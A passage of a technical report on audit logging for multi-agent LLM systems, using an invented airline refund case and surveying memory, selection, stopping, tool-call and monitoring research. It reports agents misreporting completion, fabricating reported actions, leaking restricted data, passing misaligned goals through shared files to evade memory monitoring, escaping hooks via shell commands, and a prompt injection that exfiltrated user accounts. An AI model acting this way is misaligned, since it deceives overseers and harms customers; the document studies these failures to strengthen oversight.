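Edits, merges, summaries and deletions need entries too. An edit should preserve the old text, and a merge should list the items it combined. Otherwise one harmless-looking operation can lose the record of where several items came from. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) cites research in which consolidating memories removed the authority of their original source or made unverified hearsay look like confident fact. If the airline has to erase an item's text for privacy reasons, it may still be able to keep an entry recording the deletion.

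Keeping old values can also help the agents themselves. *Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) describes a memory that presents one current value for each settled fact but retains the values it displaced. Each new observation may support, replace, contest or revoke an existing value, among other operations. In tests where facts changed over time, the paper's method for filtering out superseded material cut the share of outdated answers from 19.4% to 10.9%. On chains of repeated revisions, its accuracy stayed at 100%, while that of a method that worked out the current value only when queried fell to 25%. Its overall accuracy only matched that of the strongest retrieval method, so its advantage was in keeping answers current.

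A hook on the memory interface may not record everything that persists. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments by Das and colleagues on agents with deliberately misaligned goals. When the researchers disabled the dedicated memory interface, some agents passed those goals to later agents through shared files. The airline's definition of memory should therefore include any file that later runs can read.

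### Tracing m17 through e1 to e3

With these fields, the start of the refund run might look like this:

| Event | Field | Value |
|---|---|---|
| e1 | Case and customer | C-204, customer 31 |
| e1 | New workspace version | 1 |
| e2 | Query | "supervisor approval for refund" |
| e2 | Filter by customer | None |
| e2 | Item returned | m17, revision 1, rank 1, score 0.81 |
| e2 | Source and scope of m17 | C-118, customer 77 |
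| e3 | Version read and new version | 1 and 2 |
| e3 | Text added | "refund approved by supervisor" |
| e3 | Source of the text | m17, revision 1, returned at e2 |

An auditor can trace the text added at e3 to m17 and compare m17's customer with the one at e1. Comparing case numbers alone would not show whether the customers differ, because one customer can have several cases. The empty filter explains how m17 could be retrieved. The rank and score explain why it came first, but the score of 0.81 measures how well the text matched the query, not whether it concerned the right person.

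The airline shouldn't count on working out the owner later. In a test by So and colleagues, a language model received a list of users and had to identify the owners of stored login notes that didn't name them. It identified 69% of the owners, but none when the usernames were phone numbers. The text of m17 contains neither a name nor a username.

The owner field also has to come from a reliable source, such as the authenticated session that produced the item. If an agent fills it in from the conversation and gets it wrong, the auditor will find a matching customer and wrongly clear the item.

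### Retrieval and influence

Even a perfect record of e2 and e3 would not show that m17 caused the payment, since an item can be in the prompt without affecting the answer. Evidence that an item never entered a component's prompt is stronger, because it rules out direct influence on that component. The item could still have influenced it indirectly, for example through text from another component that had read it.

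So and colleagues measured the gap between retrieval and influence in AppWorld, a simulated environment in which agents operate apps on behalf of 99 users. They pooled 763 past logins in a shared memory and recorded separately whether another user's login reached the prompt, whether the agent acted in that user's account, and whether the account changed. In the main configuration, another user's login was among the top five items retrieved for 84.7% of the apps that the tasks required. But DeepSeek Flash acted in the wrong account in none of 60 runs with one wording of the notes and in three of 60 with another. Counting retrievals as misuse would therefore have greatly overestimated how often misuse occurred.

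The results changed when the researchers replaced the user's own login with a single login belonging to someone else and presented it as the user's record. Each of seven models then used that login in 28 to 33 of 35 runs, and the other person's account changed in 4 to 15 runs per model. This was a stress test, so it doesn't show how often such misuse occurs in practice. The setup resembles the refund run, where m17 was the only approval and nothing in its text showed that it belonged to someone else.

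When the notes named the owner in the sentence itself, with everything else unchanged, misuse fell from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs. A tag at the end of the line was much less reliable. It eliminated misuse by Grok 4.7, which had misused the login in 28 of 35 runs, but reduced misuse by Claude Sonnet 5 only from 31 runs to 28. These differences are a good reason to log the exact text that entered the prompt. A source field visible only to auditors would help them find the error but wouldn't help the agent avoid it.

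Labels don't always stop agents from misusing other kinds of memory. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) gave agents a pool of preferences, each labelled with the user it came from, and told them to treat other users' preferences only as weak hints. Agents still sometimes followed another user's naming convention in code or another customer's preferences in service tasks. The study confirmed these cases by having a language model judge them repeatedly, which is weaker evidence than So and colleagues' direct record of account use.

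In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested influence more directly by running the same task with and without an earlier user's interaction in the shared state. For example, one user might ask an agent to interpret "last year" as the past 12 months, and the agent might then apply that meaning for someone who meant the calendar year. The researchers designed such conventions by hand and paired them with later tasks that GPT-4o agents could solve without them. The earlier interaction changed the result in about 60% and 71% of runs on two sets of medical database questions and 57% on tasks in a Slack workspace. The researchers chose tasks where the convention could cause an error, so these rates shouldn't be applied to ordinary use.

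They also tried having a model remove user-specific conventions before anything entered the shared state. Contamination fell from 57% to 6% on the Slack tasks, but only from 71% to 33% on one of the medical sets. This cleaning also rewrites the evidence an outsider would see, so the log should keep the text from before and after it.

### Errors that outlive the item that caused them

Many agents store lessons from earlier runs, such as "refunds with a supervisor's note need no further check". If a faulty lesson influences a new run, the agent may derive the same lesson again from the record of that run. Deleting the original lesson would then leave the new copy in memory.

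*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) compared ways of storing experience on household, shopping and science tasks, using three models and ten rounds of learning. Agents that stored only inferred lessons succeeded on 49.0% of new tasks on average, compared with 53.5% for agents that stored only records of past runs. A third design stored the records, wrote guidance for each task when it seemed useful, and discarded the guidance afterwards. It reached 59.9%. In a closer comparison on the household tasks, Llama-4-Scout succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded its guidance and 26.7% when it kept it. The gap was much smaller for Qwen3-Coder-Next, which succeeded 96.0% of the time when it discarded its guidance and 92.7% when it kept it.

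These results suggest that keeping inferred lessons can do harm, but they don't establish that old errors were leading to new ones. To investigate that, the researchers traced lessons back to the earlier lessons they came from. Each lesson has a permanent identifier, and a rewritten or merged lesson gets a new one. The record of each run keeps the identifiers of the lessons that were in the agent's context, even after those lessons are deleted. The airline could use the same scheme to find every run that retrieved m17, along with any lesson derived from those runs.

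The researchers flagged a lesson if runs that retrieved it succeeded noticeably less often than runs that didn't. In most of the six settings they examined, lessons with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged, by up to 55 percentage points. They treat this only as an association, since agents might retrieve certain lessons mainly for difficult tasks. They also lacked the group sizes, so the 55-point gap could rest on very few lessons, and they hadn't checked the totals against the event-level logs.

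In their best-performing design, the agent discards its guidance after each task. This keeps a bad rule out of memory but also removes text that may have shaped the run, so the log should keep a copy of the guidance where agents can't retrieve it.

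## Recording how a candidate was chosen and why the run stopped

In the invented refund run, the ensemble chose between three proposals: refund the customer, offer a voucher or ask a human. Suppose the log recorded only the winner, "refund, score 0.62". An auditor couldn't tell whether any agent had proposed asking a human, the safest option and the only one that could have led to a proper approval. This matters because the airline has to change how the ensemble chooses if that proposal lost, but how the agents generate proposals if nobody made it.

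The log needs an entry for every candidate, including the losers and any that a filter removed before the selection. The entry should contain the proposal, its author, the workspace version the author read, and each score with the person, model or program that gave it. The selection needs a separate entry with the candidates, the winner, the selection rule, the tie-breaking method, any random seed and the workspace version the selector read.

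### Six ways to choose

These fields apply to every kind of selection, but each mechanism also needs some of its own.

| Mechanism | How it works | Additional fields |
|---|---|---|
| Best of several samples | A model answers the same prompt several times, and a scorer picks one answer | Number of samples requested and returned; sampling settings |
| Voting | Several agents vote | Every ballot, abstention and error; the majority required |
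| Judge model | A language model scores or ranks the candidates | Model version, full prompt, scoring scale and order of the candidates |
| Debate | Agents criticise one another's answers and revise their own | Each agent's first answer, every revision and the messages read before it |
| Routing | A model or program picks the next agent | Eligible agents, conditions tested and the route the rules required |
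| Choice of tool | An agent picks a tool | Every available tool with its description; whether the agent could use none |

The meaning of a winning score depends on the number of samples. A score of 0.9 is weaker evidence of a good answer when it is the best of fifty attempts than when it comes from a single attempt, because picking the highest score also favours answers whose scores are too high.

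A log of votes needs to distinguish rejections from errors. *The Six Sigma Agent* is one of several designs that try to make ensembles reliable through redundancy and consensus, but the benefit depends on the voting rule. *Viva La Vida* (2026), which describes a multi-agent search for mathematical proofs, attributes a verification failure to the interaction of two design choices. The verifier required its models to agree unanimously, and it counted an error against the proof.

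Suppose five judges must all accept a proof, and each has an independent 5% chance of crashing. Even if all five would have accepted it, the system rejects it with probability 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If the log records only "rejected", a reader will mistake these crashes for mathematical objections. In *Viva La Vida*, the verifier's faulty output also contaminated the system's memory without an attacker.

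A judge model's score depends on its settings. In *AgentEval*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) used a date-stamped version of GPT-4o at temperature 0, with a scale from 1 to 5 and five example ratings for each metric. They also withheld earlier scores from the judge so that it wouldn't be biased towards matching them. Their judge evaluated finished runs, but an outsider needs the same details about a judge that makes decisions during a run.

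Scores can vary even with fixed settings. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) had judges score the same traces repeatedly and measured their consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Alpha averaged 0.77. For the judge of plan quality, it rose from 0.628 to 0.814 after the researchers optimised the judge's prompt. A refund that beats a voucher by 0.04 could easily lose if an inconsistent judge scored both again.

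Agents can end a debate by agreeing on a worse answer than one proposed earlier. In one case from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), pressure to agree during peer critique suppressed a correct minority view. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists premature consensus and ignored corrections among the causes of failure. It examined only debates that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often early consensus does harm. If a log keeps only the final round, a reader can't tell whether the agents agreed from the start or a minority gave in.

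Routing is easy to overlook because it doesn't produce an answer. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) proposes a minimum trace that includes both the protocol the system should have followed and the one it applied. By comparing these two fields, an auditor could find, for example, every refund that should have gone to a supervisor but went straight to the payment agent.

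The log should record the agent's choice of tool separately from the arguments it then supplies. Guo and colleagues treat these as different types of step. In the failure taxonomy they derived from 523 traces, choosing the wrong tool accounted for 18% of failures and wrong parameters for 22%. If the log records only the call, a reader can't tell whether a better tool was available.

### Recomputing the choice at e7

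Suppose the airline's scaffold uses a scoring rule. A scoring model reads only the customer's request and one proposal, and gives the proposal a base score. The scaffold adds 0.10 for each workspace note that endorses the proposed action. It then picks the proposal with the highest total, or the earlier one if there is a tie. The only note that endorses a proposed action is m17, the approval from another customer's case, which entered the workspace in version 2.

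| Event | Proposal | Version its author read | Base score | Bonus from m17 | Total | Total without m17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e4 | Refund | 2 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| e5 | Voucher | 2 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| e6 | Ask a human | 1 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The entry for e7 lists these three candidates, the rule, workspace version 2 and the winner, which was the refund. It has no random seed because nothing in the rule is random.

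Without m17, the voucher wins by 0.06, so under this rule the stray note decided the outcome. But if the bonus had supplied only 0.03 of the refund's 0.62, the refund would still have won without m17, by 0.59 to 0.58. With a bonus of 0.04, the two proposals would have tied at 0.58, and the refund would have won because it was proposed earlier.

The proposal to ask a human loses by 0.21 with m17 and by 0.17 without it, so keeping other customers' notes out of the workspace would not have sent this case to a supervisor. The scoring rule ignores missing approvals, so the airline also needs a separate rule that sends any request above 100 euros to a human, whatever the scores. An investigator could work this out only if the log kept the losing proposal and the scoring rule.

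The calculation assumes that the proposals and their base scores would have been the same without m17. But the agent that proposed the refund had read version 2, and it might have proposed something else without m17. If a judge model had given the refund a single score of 0.62, there would also be no separate bonus to subtract. The airline would have to run the selection again without the note.

### Choices inside a model call

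A scaffold can log a choice when its own code compares the candidates, but not when the comparison happens entirely inside one model call. Suppose the airline asked a single agent what to do and it answered "issue the refund". The log could contain the prompt, the answer, the model version and the sampling settings, but no losing candidates. The entry should mark the choice as internal to the model so that readers don't take the single answer as evidence that there were no alternatives.

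In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents scientific tasks and access to specialist models. On a set of astronomy questions, the specialist scored 67%, while the agent's own language model scored 97% when it answered directly. The agents should have ignored the specialist, but they used it in 99.8% of runs. A log of their actions would show the specialist's answers, but not whether an agent had considered answering the questions itself.

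Similarly, Jia and colleagues couldn't judge plan quality in two of their three datasets because the agents' traces didn't include plans.

The airline could make more of the choice visible by having the model list options and letting the scaffold pick one. This would preserve the options the model wrote down. However, asking for a list might change the model's behaviour, and a reason written beside an option may not be the real one.

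The airline also cannot rely on recreating the candidates later. A seed lets an investigator repeat a random tie-break in the scaffold, but it may not reproduce a model's answers. When Wiedmann and colleagues ran each configuration five times, differences between repeated runs accounted for about 54% of the variance in scores among genuine attempts.

### Why a run stopped

The last entry in a log often has a status such as "complete". That word can obscure which criterion ended the run, what value triggered it and what evidence there is that the task was done, all of which an outsider needs to know.

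| Criterion | Value that triggered it | Evidence about completion |
|---|---|---|
| Declared success | The agent's message or finish command | Records the agent cites, if any |
| Verified success | The result and version of the check | What the check examined and found |
| Step, time or cost limit | The limit and the amount used | The state of the work when it stopped |
| Loop detection | The repeated actions, their number and the threshold | Whether the repeated actions changed anything |
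| Error | The error and the component that raised it | The last step known to have succeeded |
| Human stop | The person's identity and command | Their assessment, if they gave one |

For the refund run, the stopping criterion at e9 is declared success, and the trigger is the coordinator's message. The entry should also include the count of 9 events out of 30, which shows that the event limit did not stop the run. The payment receipt from e8 is evidence that the customer got the money, but there is no evidence of approval. If the coordinator had declared success on the thirtieth event, the log should have listed both declared success and the event limit as criteria.

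Benchmarks can also count a run like this one as a success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) cites research by Cao and colleagues on similar cases in a customer-service benchmark. Between 27% and 78% of the runs counted as successes contained procedural violations, such as skipping a required policy check.

Several experiments show that a single status field can mislead. In the tests by Wiedmann and colleagues, a run counted as completed if the agent submitted an answer before its time ran out. On a task about estimating the distance of galaxies from images, 53.8% of completed runs did not meet a low threshold for a genuine attempt. Across three of the four tasks, giving the small and medium models more time led to more completed runs but lower average scores.

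Some agents also record the same status whatever the result. Advani examined four agent designs in AppWorld, the simulated app environment, and found that two of them always recorded "success" when they finished. He excluded those two from his analysis because their status did not indicate whether the agent believed it had succeeded.

*CodeActionBench* (2026), a test of agents that control robots by writing code, reports missing claims separately from false ones because a budget limit can end a run before the agent gives its assessment. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) tested a gate that stopped a run if the agent omitted a required progress marker. Missing markers ended 22.7% of the runs, while premature claims of completion ended only 1.6%. Someone who saw only "stopped by the gate" could easily assume that the agents had made false claims.

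*MAESTRO* (2026), a suite for testing multi-agent systems, found that faulty runs often finish without an explicit error signal, so the absence of an error isn't evidence of success either.

### Completion only after verification

Some systems don't let the agent that did the work decide whether the work is complete. Nguyen and Tran describe a runtime in which a worker can only propose completion, by submitting a claim about the work with supporting evidence. A separate verifier decides whether to accept the claim. The verifier can read the work but not change it. If it could repair a faulty result and then approve it, the log would no longer distinguish checking from repair.

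The verifier accepts a claim only if all eleven conditions hold:

Accept = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φ₁₁.

The conditions fall into three groups:

- **The claim and its evidence.** The claim must match the current objective and state that the work is done, rather than partly done. Verification must have run in the required mode, and the evidence must meet a minimum standard.
- **The state of the task.** The task must have a clear owner and rely on up-to-date information, with no unresolved obstacle.
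- **Escalation and objections.** Difficult cases must have gone through the required diagnostic review, and someone must have dealt with any serious warnings. No recovery process or veto may still be active.

There are four possible outcomes. "Success" means that the verifier admitted the claim, "blocked" means that the problem may be fixable, and "failed" means that the work can't continue safely within its present scope. "Skipped" means that verification ran and didn't admit the claim, but the system hasn't yet decided what to do next. Recording this outcome keeps such cases from being treated as missing data. Before a blocked claim can return to the verifier, it needs a next action and a named person or component to take over.

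If the airline adopted this design and required evidence of a supervisor's approval for the same case, the verifier would block the claim at e9 because m17 belongs to a different case. This would leave a useful record and stop the coordinator from reporting success, but the ensemble would already have paid the customer at e8. To prevent the breach, the airline would have to check for approval before the payment as well.

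Nguyen and Tran's case study contains 1,800 verification events with a recorded outcome, of which 1,791 (99.5%) were successes. This figure is weak evidence about real use. Of all 1,801 events, including one without an outcome, 1,784 came from synthetic tests or other non-production activity, and 1,762 came from a single burst of reporting. Only 17 came from production, of which nine were successes and eight were blocked claims.

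Nguyen and Tran present the figures only as evidence that the runtime can leave an inspectable record, and they don't compare the runtime with a system that lacks the gate. They can't say what share of eligible tasks went through verification. In the production data, all four tasks marked as completed had a verification event, but four tasks are too few to establish much.

The record of blocked claims was also incomplete. The production entries gave only a generic reason, "verify_blocked", so nobody could tell which condition had failed. Nguyen and Tran suggest adding fields for the failed condition and the type of missing evidence. For the refund, the fields might contain "evidence below minimum" and "approval for case C-204".

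An independent check can still be wrong. *Bounded Loops* (2026) also lets a check that the worker can't write to decide whether the work is complete, but notes that someone still has to measure how often the check accepts bad work. That error rate matters more when an agent can try repeatedly. Suppose a check accepts bad work 5% of the time, and an agent submits bad work ten times for the same task. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one submission gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The log should therefore contain every attempt, not just the one that passed.

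A language model that reads the transcript may be poor at judging whether a run succeeded. Advani asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to distinguish real successes from false ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65 with any prompt tested, partly because confident closing messages misled them. Newer models may do better. Querying the airline's payment and approval records would give more direct evidence.

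Asking an agent to verify its work doesn't necessarily make it do so. Wiedmann and colleagues compared prompts ranging from no such instruction to a ban on submitting unconvincing answers, and the share of runs that checked the answer against reference data rose only from 19% to 22%. About three quarters of runs checked only the answer's format. Giving the agents a tool that scored their answers roughly tripled the share that checked against reference data and raised their scores, but the tool had access to the correct solution, which a deployed system usually wouldn't have. Because an instruction to verify doesn't show that an agent did so, the log needs an entry for each check and its result.

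### How often agents misreport completion

The best-known classification of multi-agent failures comes from Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. They developed it from close analysis of 150 traces, and their full dataset contains more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks. Four of its 14 types of failure concern stopping or checking. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) presents the classification with these shares of observed failures:

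| Type of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Unaware of termination conditions | 12.4% |
| Premature termination | 6.2% |
| No or incomplete verification | 8.2% |
| Incorrect verification | 9.1% |

Together they make up about 36%. These shares may not be fixed. *Maat* (2026), which proposes checks for multi-agent workflows, omits such frequencies on the grounds that they differ between revisions of the classification.

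*Think Locally, Explain Globally* also compares failed and successful runs. With Gemini-3-Flash, incorrect verification occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%. Incorrect verification is thus a warning sign, but a run with it can still reach the right answer.

Most of the more precise figures concern single agents. Advani studied 9,876 customer-service runs in which a program compared the final state of a database with the correct one. In 616 of the 1,730 failures, or about 36%, the agent's closing message claimed success. The share was 45% for airline tasks and 47% for retail. Across all tasks, it ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. False claims of success occurred in about 6% of all runs.

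The share was only 3% of failures in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. This suggests that outside verification discourages false claims, but Advani warns against treating it as proof, because he had only one such domain and it also differed from the rest in other ways. He identified false claims by searching closing messages for certain phrases. Human reviewers agreed with 91.5% of the labels in a sample of 200.

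Agents controlling robots also recognise success more reliably than failure. In *CodeActionBench*, the system using Astra reported success after 54 of its 55 successful attempts, but reported failure after only 70% of its failed ones. Two systems using Opus models reported failure after 36.8% and 29.3% of their failed attempts. In some of the remaining failed attempts, the agent made no claim rather than falsely claiming success.

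Some agents finish the task but fail to stop. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), agents in a simulated physical environment had to report when they had reached their goal. InternVL3.5-38B reached it in 399 runs but never reported this in 201 of them, mostly because it kept moving around. Gemini-3.1-Pro failed to report reaching the goal in only four runs. An ensemble with this problem could undo its work or make a second payment, so the log should record when the ensemble reached the goal as well as when the run ended.

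A status field also can't capture every false claim about the work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports that coding agents gave to developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). In one case from the study's wider collection, an agent said its change would ensure that certain database tables existed. The agent had made the change, but the new code discarded every command that should have created a table.

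Yang and colleagues tried to identify what was wrong with each claim in a separate collection of 395 that agents had retracted or corrected after a user challenged them. The most common problem was overstated success. For 56 of the claims, about 14%, they couldn't identify the exact discrepancy because the surviving records didn't show the relevant state of the work.

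## Recording tool calls and messages between agents

In the invented refund run, the airline pays the customer 180 euros at e8. An entry with only "refund tool, success" wouldn't show the amount, who authorised the payment or whether the airline could get the money back. The log needs a fuller record of each tool call. It also needs the messages agents use to pass work to one another, because the agent that makes a call may not be the one that decided on it.

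### The fields of a tool call

A usable record of e8 might look like this:

| Field | Value at e8 |
|---|---|
| Trace and call identifiers | Trace T-204, call 1 |
| Parent event | e7 |
| Tool and version | Refund tool, version 3 |
| Proposed arguments | Case C-204, customer 31, 180 euros |
| Executed arguments | Case C-204, customer 31, 180 euros |
| Result | Paid, receipt R-88 |
| Error | None |
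| Attempt number | 1 |
| Identity | Coordinator, acting for customer 31 |
| Permission used | Standing permission to call the refund tool |
| Approval reference | None |
| Side effect | 180 euros leave the airline's account |
| Can it be undone? | Only if the customer returns the money |

The proposed and executed arguments are the same here, but they can differ, for example if a supervisor lowers the amount or the scaffold corrects a customer number. *Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them* (2026) separates the intended call, the actual call and the result, with a policy check between the first two. If an agent tried to pay 1,800 euros and a check reduced the amount to 180, a log with only the executed arguments would make it look as if the agent had asked for 180. A blocked call has no executed arguments, but it still needs an entry.

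A log that records a tool's name without its arguments may reveal little about what the tool did. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) gives the example of a command that sets how many copies of a service are running. The command is routine unless the number is zero, which shuts the service down. Proposed standards don't always require the arguments. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) examines a draft on agent authorisation from the IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet. The draft's seven minimum audit fields include the requested action but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. A log could therefore meet the minimum without recording the amount of any refund.

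The attempt number matters most when an error leaves the outcome unclear. Suppose the refund tool times out after the payment company has already sent the money. The ensemble receives an error, tries again and pays twice. If both log entries carry the same call identifier and are numbered 1 and 2, an auditor can tell that they record two attempts at one refund. Otherwise the auditor could mistake the second payment for a separate, intentional refund.

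The airline shouldn't rely on the tool's own description to record the call's side effect. *ToolGuardian* (2026) warns that descriptions can omit hidden capabilities, so its system also examines the tool's source code and its behaviour in mock runs. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) recommends that every tool definition classify the tool's side effects and list the permissions it needs. The log can copy that classification, but it should add evidence of what happened, such as the payment receipt.

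In *Don't Prompt Your Agents*, the software suspends an irreversible action, such as sending an external email, until a human authorises it. If the airline had treated refunds this way, the refund in e8 would have waited for a supervisor's approval.

### An approval that covers the payment

The record of e8 contains an amount above 100 euros and no approval reference. If the scaffold checks for an approval at every payment, we can conclude from these two fields that the payment violated the airline's rule.

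A reference in that field alone wouldn't have been enough. If agents could fill in the field, the coordinator might have entered m17, the approval from another customer's case. The reference has to point to a record that agents can't write and that covers this payment.

Zhao and colleagues explain the difference with a hypothetical agent that emails documents. Under the firm's policy, before each email is sent, a person must approve the recipient and attachment through a separate authorisation server. For one email, the agent's log references an approval that the server recorded at 10:02:11 for the same recipient and file, and the mail system recorded the delivery at 10:02:15. These three records agree, so the email complied. For another email, the agent's log contains only a confirmation from its own chat window. The server's log is complete for that period and contains no approval, so the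 email violated the policy even though someone appears to have clicked "confirm".

A refund approval therefore needs a customer and a maximum amount as well as a case, a time and an approver. An approval for 120 euros doesn't cover a payment of 180 euros. These fields can't show whether the supervisor understood the request, a limitation Zhao and colleagues acknowledge for the email case.

*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) tests agents on a similar problem. The company's handbook requires the finance department's approval of a refund to appear in Jira, a work-tracking system. The user tells the agent that finance approved the refund by phone that morning, but that nobody has recorded the approval yet. The agent should not confirm the refund to the customer. A log of such a case should keep the user's claim in a separate field from the approval.

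When several agents share a limit, their payments can exceed it even if each one has a valid approval. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated a company in which five service roles could compensate the same customer. In 47 of 60 runs, the total exceeded the company's cap, although individual agents could stay within their own approval limits. An auditor who checked the calls one at a time could miss the violation. Finding it requires adding up each customer's payments, so every record must identify the customer in the same way.

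### Messages and handoffs

Suppose the airline later adds a payment agent, and the coordinator hands refunds over to it instead of calling the refund tool itself. The record of the handoff might contain:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Sender | Coordinator |
| Recipient | Payment agent |
| Original requester | Customer 31 |
| Task delegated | Refund 180 euros in case C-204 |
| Authority passed on | Refunds of up to 100 euros in case C-204; no further delegation |
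| Parent event | e7 |

An outsider could tell from this record that the coordinator had delegated a task that required more authority than it passed on. The payment agent could have checked the same two fields and refused the task.

A model shouldn't fill in the sender field, because it could name the wrong agent. In *L3M* (2026), the host program writes every field that identifies the sender or the time, and the model writes the rest. Each message is a single line, so text inside it can't be mistaken for a second message.

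The host can also record the wrong sender. In one run that Ma and colleagues examined, an escalation agent handed a customer to the billing agent but then wrote the final reply itself. The log named billing as the sender, and the company's records attributed a missed target to billing. A host could avoid this error by recording the agent whose model call produced the text, rather than the agent officially in charge.

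Limits on what a user may see can easily be lost when one agent passes a request to another. In another simulation by Ma and colleagues, an assistant asked a specialist agent for information on behalf of an employee. The specialist could read records that the employee was not allowed to see. Restricted information reached the employee in 70 of 90 runs, with rates from 11% to 100% across ten models. The specialist could have checked what the employee was allowed to see, but it didn't in any run.

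The researchers then changed the handoff so that it carried the employee's authenticated permissions. In 20 new runs, the assistant still answered every time and never leaked restricted information. The retest used only one model, so its rate isn't directly comparable with the earlier one. Still, the result suggests that recording the original requester's authority in the handoff can prevent violations as well as help explain them.

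Messages can also report actions that never happened. In another run, an agent without any tool for changing accounts closed a ticket with the words "concessions granted". The next agent told the customer that their account now had a priority flag. A later ticket described the concessions as still active, although a lookup of account changes just before had returned nothing. None of these messages could have met a requirement to cite the tool call that carried out each reported action.

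Short status fields can turn a tentative statement into a definite one. Ma and colleagues tested this with a manager who personally favoured an 18% discount that the pricing committee had not approved. In 38 of 150 runs, the final email to the customer misstated whether the company had approved the discount or submitted it for approval. The meaning most often first changed in the status field of the customer database. The airline should therefore keep the original message next to any field that summarises it.

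### Capturing events inside the framework

The airline could attach hooks to the software that runs its agents. AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, describe a Python package that does this without changes to the agent's code. It replaces each public method of an agent, meaning each function that other code is supposed to call, with a wrapper that works as follows:

1. The wrapper creates identifiers for the trace and the span, or takes over existing ones.
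2. It logs a start event with the method's name and a summary of the arguments.
3. It runs the original method. If the response contains a marked passage of reasoning, the wrapper logs that passage separately.
4. It logs the duration and a summary of the result. If the method fails, the wrapper logs the error and passes it on, so that the agent behaves as it would have without the wrapper.

AgentTrace also modifies common software libraries so that they log web requests and database queries. It sorts all of these events into method calls, model interactions and contact with outside systems. The events share basic fields, including the time, the agent's name and the two identifiers.

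The wrapper runs alongside the agent, so it has access to context that an outside monitor lacks. For e8, it could link the payment to the selection at e7 and to any reasoning the coordinator wrote down. The record still depends on how the package handles each value. AgentTrace, for example, logs summaries of arguments, and a summary may omit the 180 euros.

AgentTrace also keeps the agent running when logging fails. This suits a tool developers use to study their systems, but the airline could pay a refund without a record of it. For payments, the scaffold should save the proposed call before running it and block the payment if the save fails.

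Hooks miss anything that doesn't pass through them. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgentSight* that an agent can escape this kind of monitoring with a single shell command, an instruction it gives directly to the operating system. Ordinary design decisions can also let tool calls escape monitoring. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) reports an attempt to time the permission check in a real product. The attempt produced no measurements for tool calls inside fixed procedures, because those calls never went through the check.

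AlSayyad and colleagues describe AgentTrace's overhead as low because a successful call usually produces only two events and the package exports events in batches. They report no measurements of this overhead and no test of what share of an agent's actions the package captures.

### Capturing events at a boundary

The airline could instead monitor the points where agents exchange information with the rest of the computer or with other systems. AgentSight, built by Zheng and colleagues, does this at the operating system level. It uses eBPF, a technology for running small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system.

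AgentSight uses one set of probes to copy text at the functions that encrypt and decrypt network traffic, so it can read prompts and responses without changes to the agent. A second set records when the agent starts a program, opens a file or connects to another computer. A filter keeps only events from the agent and the processes it starts, directly or indirectly.

AgentSight then has to work out which model response led to which action. It uses three clues:

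- the action comes from the agent's process or one of its descendants;
- it follows a response within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds;
- a filename, web address or command from the response reappears in the action.

A second language model reads the combined trace and looks for suspicious behaviour. In one test, a coding agent followed hidden instructions on a web page and sent a file of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37, which linked the visit to the page with the sending of the file. A log of tool calls might have shown only that a script ran successfully.

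These clues can leave the cause uncertain, although Zheng and colleagues claim they establish it definitively. If two agents run in the same process and receive similar instructions at almost the same time, all three clues may fit both agents. Kernel probes also reveal little about the purpose of an action. At e8, they could record a connection to the payment company and perhaps the contents of the request, but not that the airline's rule required an approval. They also can't record what the payment company does on its own computers.

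Zheng and colleagues measured AgentSight's overhead by running the coding agent Claude Code on three tasks, three times each with and without AgentSight. Runs with AgentSight took 3.4% longer for studying a code repository, 4.9% longer for writing code and 0.4% longer for compiling a repository. Their claim of less than 3% is based on the average, 2.9%. The 4.9% difference was only 1.1 seconds, and model response times vary, so three runs may be too few to distinguish AgentSight's overhead from chance.

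### Gateways and their cost

A gateway is a checkpoint between agents and their tools. Aegis, for example, extracts the text from a call's arguments, scans it for signs of risk and applies the operator's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a human. Its record of each call contains the tool's name, the full arguments, the output, the time and the decision.

Nian and colleagues report that Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 consecutive interceptions. The added time was at most 14.7 milliseconds for 95% of calls and 23.1 milliseconds for 99%. These figures cover extracting the call, sending it to the gateway and back, classifying it and evaluating the policies. A human decision on a held call would take far longer. Because the calls were consecutive, the test doesn't show how the gateway performs when many agents use it at once. In separate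 tests, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

Aegis isn't entirely independent of the agent's software. It relies on a code library to extract the calls, and Nian and colleagues list 14 supported frameworks. (The system in *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), which uses kernel probes to monitor agents on supercomputers, is also called AEGIS but is a different tool.)

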